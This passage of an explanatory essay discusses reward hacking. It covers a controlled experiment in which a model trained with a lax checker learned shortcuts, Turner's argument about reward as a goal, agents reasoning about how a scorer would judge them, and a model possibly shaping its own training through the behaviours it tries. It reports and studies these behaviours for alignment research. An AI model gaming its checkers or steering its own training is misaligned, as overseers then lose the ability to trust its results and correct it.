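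Incentives still help predict which behaviour training will strengthen. Helff and colleagues trained two identical models on the train task with different checkers. One checker tested only the labels, and the other also tested the rule after renaming the trains and cars. Midway through training, the model trained with the first checker began earning more reward than the stricter checker would have given it, and the gap kept growing. For the model trained with the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero. Since the checker was the only difference, the experiment is good evidence that rewarding shortcuts caused the model to learn them. The experiment covers one kind of reasoning task, and the conclusion doesn't depend on whether either model had reward as a goal.

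Turner's argument is therefore a stronger objection to predictions about new situations than to predictions about training. If an agent tries both honest work and a shortcut, and the shortcut earns more, training will tend to reinforce the shortcut whatever the agent's goal. How the agent acts later, when no reward is available or its usual cues are misleading, depends on what it learned. The agents that METR investigated clearly reasoned about how a scorer would judge them, but this could reflect either a goal of scoring well or a habit that earlier training had reinforced. A model that anticipates how training will change it may also influence the outcome through the behaviours it tries, because training can reinforce only those.
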